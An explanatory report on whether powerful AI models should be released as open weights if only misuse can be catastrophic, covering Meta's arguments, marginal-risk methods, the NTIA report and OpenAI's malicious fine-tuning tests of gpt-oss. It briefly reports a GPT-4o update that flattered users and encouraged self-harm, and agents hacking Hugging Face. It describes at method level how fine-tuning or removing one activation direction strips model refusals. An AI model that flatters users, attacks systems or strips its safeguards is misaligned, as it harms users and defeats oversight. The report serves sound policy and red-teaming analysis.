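# Should powerful AI models be released as open weights if misuse is the only catastrophic risk?

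## What open weights are, and what changes if only misuse can be catastrophic

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer doesn't publish the data and code behind it. A closed model runs only on its developer's or a partner's servers, so those companies can monitor its use and cut off access. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models currently available. All four are Chinese, as are most comparable open-weight models.

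People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most powerful models, partly because they fear different things. Some worry that humans will lose control of AI systems. Others worry about a terrorist with a virus, or a government with too much power. These fears can support opposite policies, so it helps to consider them separately and ask what policy would be sensible if AI could cause a catastrophe only when people used it to do harm on purpose.

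### Weights, fine-tuning and the range of access

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them, at great expense, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Many people call releasing the weights "open source", but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, developers usually keep the training code and datasets to themselves, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. This distinction hardly matters for misuse, which doesn't require the training code or datasets.

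Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on a much smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), it takes orders of magnitude less computing power, data and expertise than the original training. Much of the appeal of open weights is that a small team can therefore adapt a model to a neglected language or a specialised job. But the same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing requests, so its trained refusals give weak protection after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

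There are several options between a locked-down chatbot and a free download. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges them along a gradient, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because such options exist. With hosted access, people send requests to a model through an app or a programming interface (API). With hosted fine-tuning, they can also train the model on their own data, but the provider keeps the weights. The start-up Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers choose their own data and training method. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* ranks the potential for misuse of hosted fine-tuning above that of ordinary hosted access and below that of published weights, because the provider can still monitor customers, keep guardrails in place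 and revoke access. Downloadable weights are the next step along the gradient, followed by fully open release, which includes data and code.

The biggest step is the one from hosted fine-tuning to download. Everything before it leaves somebody in charge of the servers.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Many of the safeguards against misuse of a closed model are separate from the model itself. Developers run filters that check requests and answers for signs of harm, but anyone running their own copy can switch the filters off. Developers can also check who their customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts, but only if people have to use the model through a service the developer controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer has no such record of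 what people do with downloaded weights.

A host can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. Licence terms are a poor substitute for a host's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

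A developer can recall a closed model, but not open weights that others have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month and which the company could not have recalled. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July. Anthropic thought the order unjustified, so the episode shows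 both that recall works and that customers of closed models can lose access for reasons the developer disputes.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even after the weights are public, running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial hardware and skill, which they think concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this, since one capable person can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else, and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

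Both sides accept most of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations signed it, including Meta, Nvidia and Google. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote much the same three days later, though he was more worried. The two sides disagree about the harm and the benefits that come from this loss of control.

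### The misuse-only assumption

The premise is that AI causes catastrophe only when people use it to do harm, never through goals of its own. Under this premise, no system schemes against its developers, copies itself to escape shutdown or takes power for itself. We adopt it to isolate one part of the problem, and many of the people quoted below think it is false.

A model can be dangerous even if misuse is the only catastrophic risk. One that does exactly what its user asks fits this assumption, but is dangerous if the user wants to start an epidemic.

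Terrorists and criminals can misuse AI, but so can states and companies, which some writers consider the larger worry. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, since such a government could train a model in secret. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is easy to be disproportionately scared of terrorism and finds it more worrying that a country like North Korea could become able to kill billions. A company that keeps the strongest model to itself might also abuse the power this gives it. Concentration of power is therefore a misuse risk too, and closing a model does not automatically make it safe.

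### What drops out of the ledger

Taking away the possibility of AI takeover changes the costs of open release and the benefits as well.

| Effect of publishing weights | If AI takeover is possible | If only misuse can be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists, criminals and states get a capable model without safeguards | Cost | Cost |
| Systems that might escape human control spread beyond recall | Cost | Drops out |
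| Outside researchers study how to keep AI under control | Benefit | Drops out, unless the work also makes misuse harder |
| The public learns sooner what AI can do | Benefit | Smaller benefit, through better preparation for misuse |
| Outsiders speed up general AI progress | Probably a cost | Cost where dangerous abilities arrive sooner |
| Cheaper products, competition, privacy, tools for defenders | Benefit | Benefit |

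Safety research remains a reason to release open weights even if only misuse can be catastrophic, because some of that research bears directly on misuse. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery of how shallow trained refusals are, including the finding that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove them. Anyone trying to build better safeguards needs to know that, whatever they think about AI takeover. Still, the research is worth much less in this case than it is to someone who expects it to help avert human extinction.

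If we assume that only misuse can be catastrophic, we have to leave preventing AI takeover out of the benefits of open release, as well as leaving loss of control out of the risks. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they count alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as a benefit. That is consistent as long as takeover remains possible, because a release could help researchers reduce the danger without adding to it.

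### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put numbers on the harms and benefits of open weights for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, saying it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

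Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model has open weights and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. Most years would have no such deaths; the average comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives only 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 takes either a chance of about 0.33% or some weight on pandemics much deadlier than Covid. Greenblatt describes the harm as heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total, and calls the estimate quite uncertain. For scale, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already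 kill an expected 2.36 million people a year at today's population, so the extra deaths would add about 4%.

Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage from the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that damage on ordinary economic grounds, GDP would have to be around 0.1% to 1% higher with open weights than if the same model were closed. Greenblatt doubts that open weights would add that much.

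The post still tentatively favors release. Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 30% chance of AI takeover, and expects perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, to die from takeover and other causes connected with AI. That is about 16,000 times the 100,000 pandemic deaths. This comparison is not in the post, but it shows why even a slight contribution to preventing takeover could outweigh those deaths. Greenblatt expects the contribution to come from safety research outside AI companies and greater public awareness, but declines to campaign for release because that would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. One commenter doubted the research benefit, having found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models; they mostly worked with much smaller ones.

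Greenblatt briefly considers the case with no risk of AI takeover and finds that releasing models at this level of ability looks net-harmful if it does not also help with larger problems later on. Assuming that only misuse can be catastrophic therefore reverses the post's verdict.

For much stronger models, assuming that only misuse can be catastrophic may strengthen the case for release. Greenblatt expects open weights to become a bad idea once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can replicate and sustain themselves without human help. Those objections rest largely on the fear of losing control. Greenblatt writes that if misalignment seemed basically solved, highly capable open-weight models might turn out to be good, depending on the situation with bioweapons. The assumption therefore removes a main reason to withhold these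 models, whereas it removes the main reason to publish a less capable model that can coach an amateur through making a weapon. In both cases the misuse risk remains, and it could be enormous if the model can invent new pathogens.

Even at the lower level, the reversal may not hold. It depends on closed models having safeguards that work, on nobody else having published a comparable model (a second release adds less risk than the first), and on how many people would attempt an attack. A commenter said that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging attack available. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support such low probabilities.

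Greenblatt guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data, or making the model unlearn it, could cut the risk two- or threefold. A threefold cut would lower the damage to between $33 billion and $330 billion a year, and the economic gain needed to offset it would fall in proportion. Greenblatt also thinks stricter screening of customers and orders by DNA synthesis companies could eliminate most of the risk at this level. With both precautions in place, ordinary benefits might justify release. Greenblatt thinks public awareness would also help prevent people from using AI to carry out a coup, a benefit that remains even if misuse is the only catastrophic risk.

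### Three positions

Advocates of open release argue, as Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* does, that spreading powerful AI widely is the best protection against its abuse, because defenders will have more resources than attackers and no single institution will hold all the power. Thinking Machines and others would judge each release by how much risk it adds beyond that from existing models and tools. Many biosecurity researchers would withhold the weights of any model above a stated level of dangerous ability.

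Which of them is right depends on several questions that the assumption leaves open. Does withholding a model achieve anything if a rival publishes a similar one a few months later? How much should the permanence of a release count against it, and can developers reduce that problem by widening access in stages? How much would a model help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and would it help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace? Can developers keep dangerous abilities out of the weights?

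## The case for open release: Meta and open-source advocates

Advocates of open release accept that some people will misuse published models, but they think society would cope with the misuse better if powerful models were widely available than if a few companies kept them to themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made this case at the greatest length, most recently in an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in July that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", although Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks the world needs closed frontier models too. Nvidia and Meta were among the first 25 signatories of Microsoft's open letter in defence of open weights.

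These advocates make several separate arguments. Someone could accept their argument about software security, for instance, and still want to withhold a model that helps people make a biological virus.

### More defenders than attackers

Zuckerberg mainly argues that a widely available model will help people trying to stop attacks more than it helps the attackers. He made this argument in July 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models. Time quoted him as saying that governments and institutions will be able to "check bad actors with less compute" as long as everyone has similar generations of models. Extra computing power lets a defender run more copies of the same model for longer, so a bank or a police force should get more out of it than a criminal with a few graphics cards.

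In 2026 Zuckerberg added a thought experiment. He argued that a person who alone had a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the holes in their own systems, making the world more secure than it is today. He emphasizes the "long tail" of systems, which presumably includes the clinics, town councils and small firms that no AI company would think to include on a list of trusted defenders.

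Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, is one good example of a defender who needed an open model. OpenAI's agents hacked it in July 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face turned to an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the security filters of closed ones. Zuckerberg cites the same incident. It shows that filters can hinder defenders, but a closed provider could reduce that problem by verifying security staff and relaxing the filters for them. A single case also gives no indication of how many attackers the same models help.

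This argument is entirely about misuse, so it still applies if misuse is the only catastrophic risk. It is much more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology, though, because a defender with more computing power can find and fix a hole in a program but can't do the same for several billion people's immune systems. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg expects widely deployed models to make software more secure, but he calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk.

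Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected in Time that large actors aren't always benevolent, and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Advocates can reply that such states can train their own models, which Amodei also believes. That seems right for China, but it is less convincing for a poorer dictatorship that couldn't afford to train a frontier model but could easily download one.

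Timing is a bigger problem. In 2024 Zuckerberg assumed that attackers and defenders would have similar models. In 2026 he wrote that defenders would in some cases have more advanced ones, and he proposed giving them a head start by having AI companies share new models with the government during training and provide engineers to help it find and patch weaknesses in critical systems. The idea is sensible, but it implies that defenders do better if they go first. It also reaches only the defenders the government has time to help. Small firms would get the model on the same day as their attackers, and many of these firms are slow to install patches. A delay before public release would help them, but Zuckerberg warns that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign developers pull ahead. He allows that a longer delay might be worthwhile if American companies led by more than a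 few months.

### Attackers who would get it anyway

Advocates also doubt that withholding a model keeps it away from determined attackers. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg pointed out that a model's weights fit on a thumb drive and that America's adversaries are good at espionage. Similarly, according to the industry letter, closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on the issue, sums up this view as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", adapting a gun-rights slogan.

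Meta's latest large release, Muse Spark Open, probably adds little for a hacker who could already have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3. Meta published the weights on 15 October 2026 and calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model that was already available to download. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives Meta's own figures, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, but beat every rival Meta listed on a test of finding and using the right software tools.

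The main objection is that attackers differ in ability and determination. A state may be able to steal or train a model, but a lone extremist can do neither and may act only if the capability is cheap and easy to get. That person's access depends on whether somebody else has already published a comparable model. The argument can therefore defend a release that trails what is already public, like Meta's, but it can't defend the first release of a dangerous ability to people who have no other way to get it. Advocates reply that the wait is short because, as Zuckerberg puts it, competitors copy and absorb innovations within months. If so, withholding a model protects against opportunistic attackers for a few months, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

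This argument does not depend on whether AI systems might escape human control, so assuming that misuse is the only catastrophic risk does not change its strength.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

Huang compares today's dispute to the one over open-source software in the 1980s, when sceptics doubted code that later became part of the internet's foundations. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people look for vulnerabilities and users can easily upgrade. Linux is the usual example.

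The security argument for open-source code applies less well to models. A vulnerability in Linux is a mistake in particular lines of code, and once someone corrects them, everyone who installs the correction is safer. A model's ability to plan an attack comes from much the same training that makes the model useful, not from an isolated mistake, and the attacker is the person who would need to install a correction. Outside researchers have shown that trained refusals are weak, but Newsroom America reports that a recent preprint found no current tamper-proofing method that withstands every attack.

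Advocates can fairly answer that it is better to know this than to take a company's word that its refusals are strong. Under the misuse-only assumption, however, this knowledge carries a risk, because attackers can use a technique for removing refusals as soon as researchers publish it. The assumption also means that outsiders don't need to search the weights for goals a model has developed on its own, though they might still find goals that people put there. A company or government could train a model to favour its own interests or build in a back door, which would be misuse by the developer. Independent researchers are more likely to catch this if they can examine the weights.

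### Stopping the harm at a later step

Advice from a model does no damage until somebody acts on it. A person who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and each step gives the authorities a chance to intervene. Zuckerberg expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge, so he wants governments to focus on limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials. He also wants them to approve new treatments faster so that society can respond to an outbreak. For cyberattacks, the equivalent defenses are patching software and, eventually, using AI to write provably secure code.

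This argument suits the misuse-only assumption well, because human attackers have to buy supplies, and sellers can check who is buying. DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, are the obvious place to start. Greenblatt gave quite a high estimate of the deaths open weights would cause, but he still thought stricter screening of these companies' customers and orders could remove most of the risk at the level of AI capability he considered.

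But screening protects people only where it exists. Zuckerberg asks governments to update their policies, but he plans to keep publishing models in the meantime. If a release depends on later controls to be safe, it would be more consistent to wait until they are in place, or at least to check how good they are before each release. The argument also hardly applies to attacks that use only ordinary equipment or unregulated materials.

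Zuckerberg argues against waiting because people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He admits that there are few precedents, and says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy". Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how adjusting would work for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

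Alexander has the best reply to this, although he expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run. He thinks the first AI-assisted attacks will be small. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, which might mean an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban everything. He concludes that safety advocates shouldn't use up their political influence demanding a ban before anything has happened.

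Astral Codex Ten also raises the strongest objection to this reply, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short interval between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Alexander considers this a real risk, but he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone will get the public's attention. Even if he is right, a ban passed after the first small attack would not retrieve models that people had already downloaded, so his argument works only if those models are too weak to cause the catastrophe. That might well be true if AI abilities grow gradually, but they may not.

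### Who controls the strongest models

The advocates' remaining argument is that open release keeps a small group from controlling powerful AI. According to Newsroom America's paraphrase, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that open source would keep power out of the hands of a small number of companies, according to Fortune (2025). By 2026 he was calling balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, which they can't do if only one side has superintelligence.

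The argument about concentrated power still applies if misuse is the only catastrophic risk, because people can abuse such power without any AI takeover, but it is weaker. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be leading AI labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". He says this in the part of his essay about keeping control of AI itself, where the danger he has in mind is a single superintelligence that no other system can check. If AI never pursues its own goals, the remaining danger comes from the people who run the lab. They may be dangerous enough on their own, but employees, courts and rival companies can restrain them to some extent.

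In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the blogger Jeremy Daly calls Zuckerberg's argument a false choice between an elite that controls superintelligence and a Meta that hands it to everyone. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, regulate high-risk uses and pay for public research. One could add that a closed model, offered as a free hosted service, could provide most of what Zuckerberg promises in his essay, from personal tutors to business tools, so spreading the benefits of AI widely doesn't by itself require anyone to publish weights.

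Advocates answer that a host can later withdraw access. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a government order aimed at foreign nationals. Alexander, who is sympathetic on this point, writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and could decide whether users are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He adds that the other ways to stay free are fewer and harder. Zuckerberg himself proposes one, a private mode in which not even Meta could see what a person's AI agent was doing. This would give users some of the independence of open weights while letting Meta update or withdraw the model. It would also remove much of the monitoring that makes closed models safer, and is hard to reconcile with his proposal that AI companies help the police identify people who misuse their systems.

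Zuckerberg's two most important arguments also conflict. He wants open release to check the power of those with the most computing resources, but he also wants police, armies and other defenders to have enough extra computing power to contain anyone who misuses the same models. A state with that advantage could always outmatch a dissident using a downloaded model, just as it could a criminal.

He could reply that institutions such as newspapers, courts, companies and other countries restrain a government together, and that a lone citizen was never going to do so. Open weights do help those institutions, because a newspaper or a small country can run a strong model on its own hardware and nobody can cut it off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model running on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory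 between them. In this more modest version of the argument, which also seems the most likely to be true, open weights give institutions some independence from AI companies but give individuals very little power against a state.

How much independence people get depends on how good the open models are. According to Newsroom America, the top eight models on one well-known ranking in October 2026 were all closed, with open models a few months behind. A developer that publishes only its second-best model gives people a fallback but does not reduce the largest concentration of power.

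### Meta's position since 2024

In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a positive AI future. In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when the company would hold a model back. It defined three levels of risk by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model did not uniquely enable an attacker who could do the same thing with existing tools.

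A model reached the critical level if it would uniquely enable at least one such scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk given how it planned to deploy the model. Meta would then stop development. At the high level, a model would help significantly with a scenario but not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release such a model, and would restrict it to a small research team until safeguards brought the risk down to moderate. The framework was stricter than the phrase "uniquely enable" suggests, since a model could stay closed without meeting that test. However, Meta took safeguards into account when it assigned a risk level, and anyone with the weights can remove many of those safeguards.

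By July 2025 Zuckerberg was promising to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune reported. The next April, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in its Muse series, as a closed model. On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a stricter framework that covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as probably high-risk before safeguards, but judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own service.

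Meta then began publishing weights again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, along with the August 2026 essay (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it built from Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model whose abilities it had considered probably high-risk in April.

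Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open has only a few sentences on safety. The company gave the model extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", and says the results showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. It evaluated the model under its current framework, "covering the most severe risks", and found that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In a passage Lambert quotes from the card, Meta says the extra training should make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without outside guardrails, and recommends that people who deploy the model add such guardrails.

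A company building a customer service tool may follow that recommendation, but an attacker won't. Extra safety training also doesn't stop a user from fine-tuning refusals away. Meta's announcement includes no results on how much the model helps someone who has done this, which would matter most for an open release. Lambert estimates that the safety training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. That is good news for users, but it also suggests that an attacker who removes the refusals would have a model almost as capable as the closed original.

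Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after unveiling Muse Wonder, a stronger model it has kept closed. Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), which draws on The Next Web, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally not open its best models, for both safety and capability reasons, but would keep releasing good ones. Five weeks earlier, according to the same report, Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not release them.

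The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. Zuckerberg could reasonably distinguish a closed model that the public can use through a service from one that a lab keeps for itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic would draw the same distinction. Meta, the best-known advocate of open release, now decides model by model whether to release the weights, and it withholds those of its strongest models. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Meta hadn't decided what to do with Muse Spark 1.3.

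### Commercial motives

Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't the company's business. Fortune (2026) notes that Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, though rivals earned more from closed models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models. Newton points out in Platformer that Zuckerberg's policy proposals also match Meta's interests: faster approval of data centres, looser limits on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

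The terms of Meta's releases also look commercial, and they protect its business better than they protect the public. Muse Glimmer came with a permissive licence, but companies that sell Muse Spark Open as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta once their revenue passes a set level. Products built on Muse Spark Open must carry a label with its name. Riley reports that the licence also bans military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert criticises these terms for discouraging adoption and expects many people to ignore them.

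Some of the case for open weights is explicitly economic. Businesses want models that they can run cheaply, adapt to their own work and keep when a supplier changes its prices. Those benefits are real and belong in any comparison with the expected harm, but they don't make an attack less likely. The same applies to much of the argument about American leadership from Zuckerberg and the industry letter. A strong American open-weight model may win customers from Chinese ones, but Chinese developers can download it too.

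Opponents of open weights also have interests. Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign the industry letter. But Google and OpenAI also offer mostly closed models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that both signed, so a company's business model does not reliably predict its position. A motive also doesn't make an argument wrong. Readers don't have to trust Meta to examine the claim that DNA screening would stop an attacker, or that open models protect small institutions from large ones. But outsiders need to see the tests to judge Meta's assurance that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release, because Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and benefits from the result.

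## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can set aside the general argument about openness and ask what people could do with this model that they can't do already. The risk this adds is called the release's marginal risk, and it can be large. The first model able to coach an amateur through making a pandemic virus would carry an enormous marginal risk if its weights went public.

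*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method. Its 25 authors include academics and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open release. The paper leaves out AI takeover, so its method fits the misuse-only assumption without changes.

### Six steps

The method comes from computer security, where analysts describe who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on several kinds of misuse, including using AI to find security holes in software.

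| Step | What the analyst works out | Their answer for finding security holes, in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for holes automatically |
| Existing risk | How much of this people can do without open models | A good deal: attackers have long had automated search tools |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Layers of security, rewards for reporting holes, and the same search tools in defenders' hands |
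| Evidence of added risk | What open models let attackers do beyond that | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How well people could adapt to the new risk | Fairly well: defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | What would overturn the answer | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attack |

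They concluded that open models added little risk in this case, but the same method led them to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, there had been real victims, and good defences were hard to think of.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. One team, for example, had shown that language models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. But the same information was on the internet, so the experiment couldn't show that the models had made anyone more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They had found a lack of evidence that open models added risk, which is weaker than evidence that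 the models added none.

The low 2024 rating for cyberattacks depended on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Because the assumption was written down, anyone relying on the rating can see that it needs checking again.

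Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used to weigh a release's benefits against its risks or to assess the downsides of not releasing, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of. People using it still have to decide how much added risk is too much.

### The NTIA report

The US government adopted the idea within months. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), replied in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a danger as marginal only if published weights make it worse than closed weights would, large AI models make it worse than other technologies such as search engines do, and future open models make it worse than those already in circulation.

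NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, set warning levels in advance, and restrict access or take other measures if a risk crossed them. It also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. During that time, officials could study the closed model and decide whether to allow the release of an open equivalent, since a restriction would achieve much less once open models had caught up.

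NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence for restricting a model might come too late for the restriction to help. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. Monitoring was a reasonable response to the limited evidence available in 2024, but it protects people only if someone does it well and can act in time.

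NTIA also warned that comparing risks in this way "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe ones exist. That misreading has become more tempting since then.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers who published weights usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are little help in judging what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to train them for harmful uses, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

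They imagined a capable adversary with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until it almost never refused requests, with little loss of ability. They then trained it further to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and, separately, in hacking.

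The comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which are open-weight, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. A developer who checked only whether the model refused would have missed this capability.

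The fine-tuned model generally scored highest among the open models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it fell short of human experts. It had a clear lead only on a new test that used experts' unpublished protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek.

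The hacking results were much weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles, then tested it on new, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Most failures came from general faults, such as wasting time or giving up too early, which training on puzzles didn't fix.

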